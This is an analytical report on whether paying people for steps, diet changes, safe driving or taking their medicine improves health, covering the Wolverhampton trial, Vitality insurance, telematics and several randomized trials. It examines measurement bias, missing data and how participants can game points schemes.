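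About 34,900 people, or 17% of the city's adults, agreed to take part. Of these, 12,767 completed a baseline period with a tracker and diet surveys, and a computer then assigned their households at random to one of four arms. For 20 weeks everyone could choose up to two challenges a week from a list of 12, two on physical activity and ten on diet. Everyone had the same app, the same points and a free tracker if they needed one. The arms differed only in the cash value of a point, which was nothing in the control arm and 0.5p, 2.5p or 3.5p in the others. The most anyone could earn from challenges was £183.05. People in all four arms could also earn up to £70 for supplying data.

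The main analysis compared the three paid arms combined with the control arm after five months. As planned, it counted only days when participants had worn the tracker for at least six hours. Participants in the paid arms walked 42 more steps a day than those in the control arm, with an interval from 170 fewer to 254 more. In a second analysis, the evaluators included days with less wear and filled gaps with readings from the same weekday up to two weeks earlier or later. This increased the number of people compared by 39%, and the difference became a statistically significant 256 steps a day (71 to 442).

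The evaluators had a reasonable case for dropping the six-hour rule. About 11% of participants wore their trackers for less than six hours a day on average, but phones sometimes supplied the step data instead, so short wear did not always mean a bad record. According to DHSC's *Annex A* (2025), the evaluators designed and agreed the change before they had access to the five-month data, so they did not pick the more flattering result after seeing both. But the government's summary, DHSC's *Better Health* (2025), gives the larger result of 256 steps in its results table before explaining in the text below that the planned analysis found no impact.

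Long before either result was available, City of Wolverhampton Council announced that residents had taken nearly 8 billion steps. A total like this mostly counts ordinary walking. Spread over 12,767 people and 20 weeks, it comes to about 4,500 steps a day each, fewer than the 7,438 they averaged before the challenges began.

The results for each arm make the 256 steps harder to interpret:

| Arm | Most a person could earn from challenges | Points earned per week | Steps a day compared with control | Missing activity data at five months |
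|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | £0 | 48 | – | 72% |
| Low reward | £26.15 | 66 | +106 | 65% |
| Medium reward | £130.75 | 88 | +736 | 63% |
| High reward | £183.05 | 98 | −4 | 61% |

The step figures include short-wear days, and the points are averages for people still using the app at the end. Nearly all of the increase in steps comes from the medium arm. The average gain in the low and high arms, weighted by the number of people in each, is only about 57 steps. It would be odd for £131 to make people walk more and £183 to have no effect. Tagliaferri and colleagues found a similar spike in the medium arm under the planned rule and thought it was probably due to chance.

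Points, by contrast, rose steadily as the payments increased. People in the high arm earned twice as many as those in the control arm, yet their step counts were almost identical. Some of the extra points came from diet challenges. Others may have gone to people who claimed credit for what they already did, since the app awarded 50 points for maintaining a current level for up to three weeks. The app also stopped raising the step target at 8,000 a day, so the target could rise only slightly for people who started near 7,400.

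### How a reward can raise steps without more walking

A tracker counts steps only while its owner is carrying it. Suppose someone walks 7,000 steps every day but wears her tracker only during the working day, when she takes 3,000 of them. When she is offered vouchers for steps, she starts wearing it on her evening dog walk too, and the app records 4,500 steps even though she walks no more than before. If one in six people in the paid arms did this and nobody in the control arm did, the paid arms would appear to gain 250 steps a day, almost exactly the difference in the second analysis.

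Syncing can have a similar effect. The app receives a day's steps only if the tracker connects to it, and people who are paid for steps have more reason to fix a failed connection. If they do so mainly after active days, their recorded average goes up.

The six-hour rule gives only partial protection. It removes the days with the least complete records, but a reward might turn a five-hour day into a seven-hour one and so bring it into the analysis.

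Tagliaferri and colleagues suggest that some participants put the tracker on to meet a target and then took it off, or wore it when they expected to earn rewards, such as before a long walk. But they lean towards another explanation, that people who wear trackers briefly respond more strongly to money. In support, they report no discernible differences in wear time "between the pooled reward arms". It is unclear from this wording whether they compared paid participants with unpaid ones, which is the comparison that matters. Even if both groups wore trackers for the same number of hours, paid participants could have chosen the hours when they walked most. Altered tracker use is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the 256 steps, but the evaluation doesn't show that it happened.

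Moderate-to-vigorous activity rose by 1.9 minutes a day in the second analysis, with similar increases in all three paid arms. However, about 70% of participants used the trial's free tracker, which counted these minutes only when the wearer switched on an exercise mode. The evaluators infer that the true effect may be larger than their estimate, because people who forgot to switch it on would have had some activity missed. This follows if both groups forgot equally often, but if payment reminded people to switch on the mode, the estimate is too high.

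Steps and active minutes measure only behaviour. The trial had no blood tests or blood pressure readings. Self-reported weight was 0.26 kg lower in the paid arms, with an interval from 0.76 kg lower to 0.24 kg higher.

### Diet gains that rest on memory

The clearest gains in Wolverhampton were in diet. After five months, participants in the paid arms reported eating 187 g of fruit and vegetables a day, compared with 166 g in the control arm, a difference of 21 g (interval 14 to 28). Fibre rose by 0.35 g a day, and sugar and saturated fat did not change significantly.

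All of this comes from Intake24, an online survey in which people list everything they ate and drank the previous day. Participants completed it once or twice at each stage. Their reported intake averaged about 1,200 calories a day, which is implausibly low for adults and suggests that many left food out.

If both groups forget the same foods equally often, the comparison can still be roughly right. However, the paid participants had more reason to spend weeks on challenges such as eating more fruit, and had to record what they did to earn the points, so they might well have become better at remembering the fruit they ate. A standard portion is 80 g, so the whole 21 g difference would appear if about one in four of them remembered one extra portion. The reported gain was larger in the high arm (29 g) than in the low arm (16 g), but we would expect that whether money changed what people ate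 or only how closely they noticed it.

The evaluators also revised their rules for cleaning the diet data after seeing the first results. DHSC had realised that the original rules were based on a misunderstanding of how the national diet survey handles its data, and it consulted the evaluators and the trial's steering committee about the correction. This was a good reason to change the rules, but rules chosen after the results are known protect less against bias than rules chosen beforehand.

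### Missing data that differ between groups

Paying people also makes them more likely to keep supplying data. By the fifth month, 72% of the control arm had no usable activity data, compared with 61% of the high arm. For diet data, the figures were 56% and 41%. Such differences in missing data can create a difference in results between groups, or hide one, even if every measurement is accurate.

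In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, the reward has no effect on walking. Keen walkers take 8,000 steps a day and send in their data whether or not they are paid. Less keen walkers take 6,000 and send data only if paid. In the control arm, 28 people send data, all of them keen, and they average 8,000 steps. In the high-reward arm, 28 keen walkers and 11 less keen ones send data, and the average is about 7,440, so the reward appears to cut walking by about 560 steps a day.

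The bias can also make the reward look more effective than it is. If paid participants who miss their targets get discouraged and leave, only the successful ones remain.

Tagliaferri and colleagues adjusted for this with inverse probability weighting. They used baseline characteristics to estimate each person's chance of supplying data, then gave more weight to those who stayed despite being likely to drop out. Someone who had a 25% chance of staying, for example, counts as four people. The method works if people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to walk more whether they stay or leave. It can't correct for unrecorded factors, such as a new job or a loss of interest, as the evaluators acknowledge.

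More than half of the workers at BJ's skipped the surveys and screenings, but the proportions were similar at programme and control stores, so the missing data were less of a problem for the comparison.

### How people can game a points scheme

Wearing a tracker more often is not cheating, but people can also game a scheme deliberately, and the rules of the Wolverhampton app show where this is possible.

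1. The app set a person's first targets from the activity and diet recorded in the baseline period. Someone who expected rewards could take it easy that week, or leave the tracker off during walks, and get an easier target.
2. Each week the participant chose whether to "maintain" a level for 50 points or "go harder" for 100. Partly meeting a harder target still earned 50 points, while partly meeting a maintenance target earned nothing. A person with no intention of doing more was therefore better off choosing the harder option.
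3. The participant then supplied evidence. For steps this was tracker data, which a more active relative could produce by wearing the device. For diet it was a daily record of food swaps, backed by a grocery receipt, a photograph or a quiz. A receipt shows what someone bought, and a quiz tests what they know.
4. The app awarded the points, usually within a day, and people in the paid arms could exchange them for vouchers. In the high arm a completed harder challenge was worth £3.50.

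Only the third step needs any deception. The second breaks no rules at all, so a fraud check would never catch it.

It is hard to know how often people fake steps, because a successful fake looks the same as a real walk. The cases a payer catches are only a minimum. Tagliaferri and colleagues describe the pilot's fraud detection as strong and recommend using National Health Service logins to verify identity. Logins would make it harder to open several accounts, but they wouldn't show who was wearing the tracker. The evaluators also removed extreme readings, which would exclude a fake 60,000 steps in a day but not a fake 6,500.

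The trial's results give a rough upper limit on faked steps. Under the six-hour rule, the top of the interval for the difference between the paid arms and the control arm was about 254 steps a day. If one in 20 paid participants had added 5,000 false steps a day, the difference would have been 250 from faking alone. More faking than this is unlikely unless real walking fell at the same time or the evaluators' filters removed the false readings. The limit applies only to the days that the evaluators analysed, and it doesn't cover diet challenges, where the evidence was easier to fake. A scheme with larger rewards could attract more cheating.

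### What Goodhart's law explains

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, holds that a measure becomes a worse measure once people use it as a target. Before anyone pays for steps, a high count usually means a lot of walking, because people have little reason to produce one any other way. Payment gives them a reason to raise the count by other means, such as wearing the tracker at the right moments or lending it to a jogger. The count may still rise with walking, but it is a less reliable measure of how much someone walks.

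The law fits the Wolverhampton points well, because they doubled between the control arm and the high arm while steps stayed the same. It would also explain any change in how people wore their trackers or used the exercise mode. It applies less clearly to the diet surveys, because participants were paid for completing them whatever they answered. But the challenges targeted fruit, and the habit of noticing it could have carried over to the surveys.

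The law explains very little of what happened at BJ's. Workers could earn money for finishing modules, surveys and screenings, but not for saying they exercised, so if they exaggerated, politeness or embarrassment is a more likely cause than a reward. The law also doesn't explain the flat clinical results. A $25 gift card did not make blood pressure readings less accurate, and the readings still showed no detectable improvement.

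## Insurance that rewards physical activity

The Wolverhampton scheme ran for 20 weeks, whereas an insurer can reward activity for as long as someone keeps a policy. It also records what it pays out when policyholders fall ill or die, so it is well placed to find out whether the rewards improve health. However, the main studies of Vitality's scheme count the days on which members earned points.

### How the policy works

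Discovery, a South African insurance group, started Vitality in 1997, and insurers now use the programme in several countries. In the UK, members can earn points for steps, half an hour of exercise at a raised heart rate, or a visit to a partner gym. Points earn the weekly coffee and cinema ticket, and also count towards an annual status that brings discounts on gym membership, flights and hotels, according to *The impact of short-term incentives on physical activity* (Hajat, Hasan and colleagues, 2019). Some insurers also reduce the price of the policy. Customers of John Hancock, a US life insurer, may be able to lower their premiums through exercise, diet and screenings, Apple World Today reports.

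A more expensive reward is an Apple Watch that members pay off by exercising. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018) gives the UK terms for a watch that retailed at £329. Members paid £29 upfront and then 24 monthly instalments that depended on the points they earned each month. The instalment was £12.50 for fewer than 40 points, £10 from 40 points, £7.50 from 80, £5 from 120 and nothing from 160. Reaching 160 points takes 20 days of 12,500 steps. The total price therefore ranged from £29 for a member who reached 160 points every month to the full £329 for one who never exercised.

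Like the deposit scheme in Hong Kong, this incentive relies on people's dislike of losses. Near the end of a month, some members can't reduce that month's bill by exercising more. A member with 125 points and two days left, for example, can't reach 160, because a day earns at most 8. Many members also get a discount without exercising more than before. Judging by the activity that Hafner and colleagues report, UK buyers averaged roughly 65 points a month before they ordered the watch, which was already enough for the £10 instalment.

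### How the insurer can gain

Zhu (2017) names three possible sources of profit for car insurers that track their customers' driving: safer behaviour, a better selection of customers and higher retention. All three also apply to health and life insurance. Members who become healthier claim less. A discounted watch may attract people who already run, just as a wellness programme may attract staff with lower medical costs. Keeping members longer raises profit even if they don't exercise more. If an insurer spends £200 to win each customer and then earns £100 a year from each, a customer who leaves after two years brings no profit, and one who stays for five brings £300.

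Even among existing members, those who took the watch were already somewhat more active. Hafner and colleagues found that UK members who took it had been active on 13.2 days a month beforehand, compared with 12.0 for those who didn't. About 25% of the UK members they studied took the watch, but only 6% of those who were both obese and in the least active quarter did. The study covered only people who already had policies, so it can't show whether the watch attracted new customers.

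Selection could also account for reported savings on claims, since the people who sign up may have had lower costs to begin with. German health insurers must by law use incentives to promote healthy behaviour, and *Effects of Incentives on Adherence to a Web-Based Intervention Promoting Physical Activity* cites evidence that spending about €30 per person a year on incentives reduces an insurer's costs by about €100. That return is close to the $3.27 saved per dollar once estimated for workplace programmes, where selection is also a possible explanation.

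### The 34% rise in active days

Discovery commissioned Hafner and colleagues at RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute, to evaluate the watch scheme. Discovery and Vitality supplied the data, which covered 422,643 members in the UK, the US and South Africa between 2015 and 2018. About 91,000 of them took the watch. The researchers estimate that taking the watch was associated with 4.8 more recorded activity days a month, a 34% rise. Both figures are simple averages of the three countries' results. The gain was 3.6 days in the UK, 4.7 in the US and 6.1 in South Africa, and weighting by the number of watch users lowers the average to about 4.3.

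Everyone in the study was already in Active Rewards, the weekly reward scheme, so there was no comparison group without rewards. The 34% is an estimate of what the watch added to those rewards.

The researchers compared each watch user's recorded activity before and after the order date, and used the other members to adjust for seasons and general trends. This removes the effect of constant differences between people, such as a lifelong love of running, but not of changes that happen at the same time as the order. Someone who decides in January to get fit may order a watch because of that decision, and might have exercised more without it. Hafner and colleagues found no unusual trend in the two months before people ordered, which makes a gradual build-up less likely but doesn't rule out a sudden decision to get fit.

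The watch may also have recorded walks that a phone left on a desk would miss. Members with only the weekly rewards have less reason to record activity after their 12th point, whereas a watch user needs about 37 points a week for a free month. To check for these differences in recording, the researchers repeated the analysis for members who had logged at least one heart-rate workout before ordering, and so probably already owned a good tracker. The table shows the rise in monthly activity days for both groups, with the percentages in the last column converted from the reported coefficients by RAND's method.

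| Country | All members | Members who had already logged a heart-rate workout |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 27.7%, from 13.2 days | 11.2%, from 13.5 days |
| US | 30.6%, from 15.3 days | 26.5%, from 19.4 days |
| South Africa | 44.2%, from 13.9 days | 13.8%, from 16.6 days |

Hafner and colleagues expected smaller percentage gains in the second group because it was already more active. That may explain part of the drop in South Africa, but it explains little of the drop in the UK, where both groups started from almost the same level. The UK gain fell from 3.6 days to about 1.5, so better recording could account for more than half of the 3.6 days, although people who already owned a tracker might also respond less to a new one.

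Gym visits are better evidence of a real change because the gym verifies them. Among members who had used a gym before, visits rose by 8 to 10.5%, even though the watch made it easier to earn points elsewhere. In the UK, that is about one extra gym day every two months. Both checks suggest that UK members who took the watch became more active, but by closer to 10% than 28%.

The researchers also left out everyone who had since quit Vitality, which would exaggerate the scheme's effect if people who lost interest were more likely to quit. In the UK, obese, inactive members had the largest percentage increase in activity, at 160%. But the researchers picked this group partly for its low earlier activity, so some of that increase is probably regression to the mean.

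Vitality's *behaviour change study*, a web page for customers, describes watch users as "34% more active". The researchers counted the days on which someone's recorded activity passed a threshold, so a few extra steps can add a whole day to the count.

### Longer follow-up

Hafner and colleagues reported that the gain lasted for all 24 months of instalments. However, their analysis over time grouped all months from the sixth onwards together, and *The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023) gives their average UK follow-up as only about six months. This later RAND study used records from January 2016 to September 2022. Members had 40% more activity days a month with their first watch, and the increases for a second and third watch were 13% and 11%. RAND's summary of the study lists no funder.

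Romanelli and colleagues used an interrupted time series, in which researchers look for a change in level or trend when something new begins. They compared watch users with their own earlier records and with members who never took the watch, and adjusted for sex, body mass index, smoking and calendar month. The watch was not randomly assigned, so members' decision to get fit could explain the first increase. Anyone on a third two-year watch plan has stayed with the scheme for at least four years, so the later figures come from the members it suits best.

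Neither RAND study was designed mainly to test the weekly rewards. Hajat and colleagues tried to test them by comparing the two years before the rewards began in the UK with a one-year period afterwards. Among 11,881 members, the average number of days per year with points rose from 60.8 to 94.8. All four authors worked for Vitality companies.

The study had no control group, and its breakdown by type of activity suggests that the way activity was recorded also changed. Gym days fell from 38.6 to 29.7 a year, while days with points for steps rose from 19.3 to 59.3. Some members may have swapped the gym for walking. But wearable trackers were also becoming more popular, so a long walk to work that earned nothing in 2013 could have earned points in 2016.

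Hajat and colleagues used self-reported exercise as a check, because members got points for completing a health questionnaire whatever they answered. Reported exercise rose from 142 to 207 minutes a week. This suggests that exercise really increased, unless members over-reported it, as workers at BJ's may have done. When the researchers grouped members by how active they were at the start, the biggest gains again came from the least active third, who went from 8.5 active days a year to 47.1. The most active third went from 131.7 to 153.7.

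Some of the figures are inconsistent. The least active third reportedly met international exercise recommendations in 4.9 weeks of the year before the rewards began. That would require at least 24 active days under the paper's definition, but this group averaged 8.5 such days.

The paper also reports that the relative risk of death from inactivity fell by 7% in the least active third. This figure is an estimate based on members' recorded activity and published research on exercise and mortality, not a count of deaths. A member's estimated risk therefore falls if her phone starts recording a walk she was already taking.

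### Easier targets and unchanged steps

A randomized trial in the UK avoids several of these problems. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, it ran from November 2023 to March 2024 in an app that operated alongside a health insurer's usual rewards. The researchers invited members with little recorded activity. After a six-week baseline period, the app randomly assigned 714 of them to either the insurer's standard points schedule or a personalized one that initially gave points for fewer steps.

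For six weeks, participants received a £5 voucher for each week in which they earned at least 12 points. People on the personalized schedule could move to harder levels as they succeeded and moved back a level after two failures in a row. Most of them could also earn an extra £15 for reaching 12 points in all six weeks. The trial mainly compared 307 people who had both the easier thresholds and this bonus with 322 people on the standard schedule. The first group reached the weekly goal more often, but the researchers detected no increase in weekly steps.

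In a simple example, three people walk the same distance every day of the week. The standard schedule gives 3 points for walking 7,000 steps in a day, and an easier one gives 3 points for 3,000.

| Person | Steps a day | Weekly points at 7,000 steps | Weekly points at 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 4,000 | 0 | 21 |
| Cara | 7,500 | 21 | 21 |

With the easier threshold, the share of people who reach 12 points doubles from one in three to two in three, while average steps stay at 4,667. Ben collects £5 a week for walking he already did. Cara could walk less and still earn the voucher, since four days of 3,000 steps would now be enough. Ann is only 500 steps short, so she now has a target worth trying for. Whether total steps rise depends on how many people respond like Ann.

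The researchers acknowledge in the registry entry that the goal measures success under each person's own schedule. But they rewrote the entry in February 2026, almost two years after the trial ended. The previous version described a trial with 20,200 participants and listed daily steps first among several primary outcomes. In the new version, reaching the weekly goal is the only primary outcome and steps are secondary. The researchers may have been correcting an entry that no longer matched the trial. Even so, the main outcome is now the one that improved, and the entry doesn't show that they chose it before seeing the results.

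The app also lacked data for some people in some weeks, and these gaps differed between the groups. The entry gives no confidence interval for the effect on steps, so it is unclear how large an increase the trial could have missed.

### Whether early success builds a habit

Supporters of easier thresholds can reply that people need some success before they will try anything harder. Someone who walks 3,000 steps a day has little reason to attempt 7,000, but after a few weeks of earning vouchers she might attempt 4,000 and then 5,000. Evidence from health screening gives this argument some support. In Illinois, people who attended a first screening because of a reward were more likely to attend later ones.

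The trial detected no rise in steps over six weeks, which is long enough to see whether a rise begins but too short to test the whole idea. The least active participants started four levels below the standard schedule. If they moved up one level after each successful week, they would reach that schedule in the fifth week at the earliest, and a rule about their average points over the previous six weeks could delay them further. To test for a habit, researchers would need to compare the two groups' steps after the vouchers stop. The earlier registry entry listed steps in the four weeks after the trial as an outcome, but the current entry doesn't.

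### Safer driving and safer drivers

Car insurers also reward behaviour that a device records, and they can check the result against accident claims. Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2019) studied a US insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. Customers knew it tracked mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, and the insurer scored their driving to set a discount or surcharge at renewal. The data covered more than a million drivers between 2012 and 2016.

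Drivers who accepted the monitoring device were less risky than those who declined it. To measure how much of this was due to safer driving, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change over the same periods among drivers without the device. Drivers made 23% fewer claims while they had the device. Because they had it for only 142 days on average, Jin and Vasserman estimate that the reduction would be 30% over a full six months of monitoring. The change in behaviour explained 64% of the difference in risk between the two groups. Most of the rest presumably reflects selection, since safer drivers were more likely to opt in.

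This is a much better result than in Illinois, where selection could explain the whole difference in medical spending. It is also more convincing than a rise in steps, because the device doesn't record the outcome. The analysis focuses on liability claims, which are harder for a driver to leave unreported because they involve another party. But these drivers chose to take part, and the researchers left out the 27% who started monitoring and didn't finish.

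The method compares driving during and after monitoring, so the 30% estimate counts only improvements that end when the device is removed. If monitoring taught some people to brake gently permanently, their lower claims afterwards would look like selection, as if safer drivers had chosen to be monitored.

The insurer also profits from knowing who its safest customers are. Suppose every company would charge a driver $100, and her insurer learns from monitoring that she is 30% safer than assumed. It can keep her with a discount much smaller than $30, because its competitors don't have the data. Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring raised the company's annual profit by $7.90 per driver, or nearly 24%.

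### Rewards for not using a phone at the wheel

Randomized trials have tested whether insurers can reduce phone use while driving. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-week trial with 2,020 customers of the US car insurer Progressive. At the start, the median driver handled a phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving.

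One group of drivers could earn up to $50 at the end for low phone use, much like an ordinary insurance discount. Another received weekly messages comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers. Neither group's phone use differed significantly from the control group's. A third group received the messages and could also earn the $50, and it cut handheld use by 38 seconds an hour, or about 15%. When the researchers split the same $50 into weekly amounts that drivers would lose by using their phones too much, handheld use fell by 56 seconds an hour, or 21%. Doubling the money did not increase the effect, and chance could explain the differences between these versions.

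Drivers could cheat by relabelling a trip in the app as one they had taken as a passenger. The researchers repeated the analysis without relying on these corrections, and the same three groups still showed significant reductions. But the quarter of drivers who used their phones most did not cut back, and the effects were no longer detectable after the messages and payments stopped. Hard braking did not change, and the researchers had no data on crashes. They calculate that a sustained nationwide version could prevent up to a billion hours of distracted driving, assuming everyone would respond like the 12% of invited customers who agreed to take part.

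A second trial had a more lasting result. *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (2024) covers 1,653 Progressive customers who had handled their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. Some could earn points for using their phones less and compete on a weekly leaderboard. Handheld use fell by as much as 28%, and the improvement continued after the games ended, according to Otto (2024). But Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues (2023), in *FEEDBACK trial*, cite an earlier study in which drivers improved while an incentive was available, then became worse than they had been at the start once it was removed.

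### Illness, death and claims

No randomized trial seems to have measured the effect of activity-linked insurance on illness, death or medical claims. A trial that counted deaths would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of members would die within five years without the rewards, and the rewards reduced that risk by 7%, as Hajat and colleagues modelled for the least active. Researchers would need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more in total than RAND had across three countries. A trial based on medical claims would be more practical, because claims are much more common than deaths and health insurers already record them.

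Such a test may be coming for car insurance. Stevenson and colleagues planned to randomize 3,610 Australian drivers aged 18 to 20, with police-reported crashes as the main outcome. Drivers in the intervention group get feedback on their driving and start with AU$120, losing AU$24 for each month they miss a safety target. The design imitates an insurance discount that shrinks after risky driving. The Shire of Goomalling was still publicising the study in January 2025 (*FEEDBACK Trial*, 2025), and the researchers do not appear to have published results yet. Each driver's target depends on their own past driving, much like the personalized step thresholds, but the main outcome is the same for everyone.

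## What happens to health, and what happens when payment stops

In Singapore, Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues (2016) tested a scheme that paid office workers to walk. Their trial, *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity*, randomized 800 employees of 13 organisations. They measured activity with a device that was not used to calculate the payments, took clinical measurements, and repeated both six months after the payments ended. Activity-linked insurance, which is more complex, still lacks a test of this kind.

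### Paying for steps in Singapore

The trial had four groups of about 200 people each. The control group got no tracker or rewards, and a second group got only a Fitbit. A third got a Fitbit and S$15 (about US$11) for each week of 50,000 to 70,000 steps, or S$30 for 70,000 or more. The fourth could raise the same amounts for charity. Before each payout, people in the two rewarded groups signed an oath that the steps were their own. The cash group averaged 8,300 steps a day before the trial, or about 58,000 a week, so many of them could earn money without walking more.

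Everyone wore a sealed accelerometer for a week at the start, at six months and at twelve months. When the payments ended at six months, the cash group was taking 1,050 more steps a day than the control group (95% interval 600 to 1,490). Almost half of that gap came from a fall of 480 steps in the control group. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that people may have been unusually active at the start because they had just joined a study. The cash group was also taking 700 more steps a day than the Fitbit-only group.

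The Fitbits that determined the payments showed a much larger gap. People wearing them averaged 11,010 steps a day in the cash group and 8,550 in the Fitbit-only group, a difference of 2,460. The two comparisons aren't exactly equivalent, because the Fitbit averages cover the whole six months and only the people still wearing one. But a payer relying only on the Fitbit records would have estimated the effect of cash at more than three times what the sealed devices showed. The sealed-device comparison was also skewed, because the cash group wore those devices for longer at six months, and adjusting for this made the differences smaller.

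The main outcome was time spent in moderate-to-vigorous activity, counted only in stretches of at least ten minutes. The cash group did 29 more minutes a week than the control group (10 to 47), and the charity group did 21 more (2 to 39).

Health did not detectably improve in any group. At six months, average systolic blood pressure was 2.9 points lower in the cash group than in the control group (interval 7.1 lower to 1.4 higher), and average weight was 0.7 kg higher (0.3 lower to 1.7 higher). The participants had little room to improve, since they averaged 35 years of age and only 9% had high blood pressure. An average of S$620 per person bought no measurable health benefit, but the blood pressure interval includes falls large enough to matter to a patient, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra walking.

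### Why more steps may not improve health

A surrogate measure fails when a programme improves it without improving the outcome it stands for. This can happen with steps if, for example, people add the least useful kind. In Singapore the cash group took about 7,350 more steps a week than the control group. If brisk walking is roughly 100 steps a minute, its extra 29 minutes of brisk walking account for about 2,900 of them. The rest came from slower walking or shorter bursts, and the scheme paid as much for a slow walk as for a fast walk uphill.

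Finkelstein and colleagues suggest paying for brisk minutes instead. *Fixed Versus Lottery Incentives for Promoting Engagement With a Cadence-Based Smartphone App*, a trial from May 2026, tested an app that similarly pays people to meet walking-pace goals. The trial measured how much fairly healthy volunteers used the app, so its effect on diseases such as hypertension is still unknown. Unpaid games show a similar gap between steps and harder exercise. *Community activity intervention reduced sitting time and improved population physical activity levels*, from January 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which games added about 1,610 steps a day. Their effect on moderate-to-vigorous activity was 0.31 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.80.

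People can also cancel out the benefit of exercise by eating more or resting more, which researchers call substitution or compensation. The extra 1,050 steps in Singapore are about 0.8 km of walking, which might use 40 kilocalories, less than a plain biscuit contains. Extra rest is a less likely explanation for the Singapore results. If someone walked at lunchtime for the money and then skipped an evening walk, the accelerometer's daily total would reflect both changes, so the 1,050 steps are already a net gain, at least among people who wore the device all day. Finkelstein and colleagues report nothing about what participants ate.

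The IDEA trial, published by Jakicic and colleagues in 2016, tested wearable trackers for weight loss, without payment for steps, and its result looks like substitution. The American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016) reports that 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35 followed a low-calorie diet, exercised more and attended group counselling. After six months, half began recording their progress on a website and the other half got a wearable device. At 24 months the website group had lost 5.9 kg and the wearable group 3.5 kg, according to *Exercise in Obesity*.

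A 2025 review, *Guideline-Based Digital Exercise Interventions for Reducing Body Weight and Fat*, reports that physical activity in IDEA did not differ significantly between the groups, so people with a tracker had no clear extra exercise to offset by eating more. A high step count might still have encouraged them to eat more as a reward, or the tracker might have drawn their attention away from food. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's page *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)* reports that both groups improved their diets. Trackers don't generally seem to hinder weight loss. *Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* pools four trials that measured weight and finds no significant effect in either direction.

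*Effect of Behaviorally Designed Gamification With Social Incentives on Lifestyle Modification* tested exercise games for a year in people with type 2 diabetes. Two versions of the game raised activity compared with a control group. Weight and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, fell significantly in every group, including the control group, and the games made no significant difference to either. Without a control group, a vendor could have truthfully reported more steps, lower weight and better blood sugar, and a payer could easily have credited the games with the health improvements.

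### Paying heart patients to take their pills

Taking medicine ought to be a better target for payment than walking, because drugs such as statins have reduced heart attacks in randomized trials, so getting people to take them should improve their health. *Effect of Electronic Reminders, Financial Incentives, and Social Support on Outcomes* (2017) reports the HeartStrong trial, which tested this on 1,509 people who had recently left hospital after a heart attack. For a year, 1,003 of them had electronic pill bottles, a lottery that rewarded taking the medicine, and support from people they knew. The other 506 received usual care.

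The programme did not delay deaths or returns to hospital for heart and circulatory problems. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events in the two groups, was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.52. HeartStrong provides little evidence about whether taking more pills improves health, because patients hardly took more. Average adherence was 46% in the programme and 42% under usual care, a difference that chance could explain. If taking every pill halved a patient's risk compared with taking none, four extra percentage points of adherence would cut the risk by only 2 or 3%, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

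Only about one in five of the patients the researchers contacted took part. Those who agreed may have been more careful with their medicine than those who didn't, although at 42% adherence they had plenty of room to improve.

### How much health a few hundred steps could buy

Older people at risk of heart disease can benefit more from walking than office workers in their thirties. Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Gamification, Financial Incentives, or Both to Increase Physical Activity*, report the BE ACTIVE trial of 1,062 such patients, whose average age was 67. Everyone got a tracker and chose a higher step goal. One group received $14 a week and lost $2 for each day they missed the goal. A second played a game with points and levels, a third had both, and a control group had neither. Over twelve months, the money added 492 steps a day compared with the control group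 (140 to 844), the game added 538 (186 to 890), and the two together added 868 (516 to 1,220).

The researchers measured steps rather than deaths. NHLBI, which funded the trial, used earlier studies to link the participants' total increase of more than 1,500 steps a day and 40 minutes of moderate exercise a week to a 6% lower risk of premature death. But steps also rose substantially in the control group, and the money added only about 500 a day. If the benefit is proportional to steps, that corresponds to a reduction in risk of about 2%.

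Suppose that 10% of patients like these would die within five years without the payments. A 2% reduction brings the figure down to 9.8%. The number of people that a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the payments, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance threshold. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.098, n is about 350,000. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, the expected number of deaths would be 200 without payments and 196 with them, but chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 19. The smallest effect such a trial could reliably detect is a fall in risk from 10% to about 7.5%. Under the same proportional assumption, that would take more than 6,000 extra steps a day, while BE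 ACTIVE participants averaged only about 5,000 steps a day at the start.

Blood pressure is easier to study because everyone in a trial has a reading. Judging by the width of the Singapore interval, a trial of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, and a trial ten times as large could detect a difference of about 2. Walking an extra 500 steps a day might lower blood pressure by less than 2 points.

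We should therefore expect a trial of a few thousand people to find more steps and no change in health whether the steps help a little or not at all. A small benefit could still be worth having. If everyone earned the maximum $14 a week for five years, the scheme would cost $3,640 per person and prevent one death for every 500 people, which is about $1.8 million per death prevented. The true cost would be lower because people miss some of their goals, and they might benefit in other ways too.

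All of this depends on the 6% estimate, and studies that relate steps to death are mostly observational. Adjusting for known illnesses may not remove selection bias. Someone with undiagnosed heart failure, for example, walks less and is likely to die sooner, which makes walking look more protective than it is. Measurement error tends to weaken the relationship instead, because a few days of tracker data are a poor record of how much somebody walks over many years. The benefit also may not be proportional to the number of steps added, since the first extra steps could help an inactive person more than later ones.

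### What remains after the last payment

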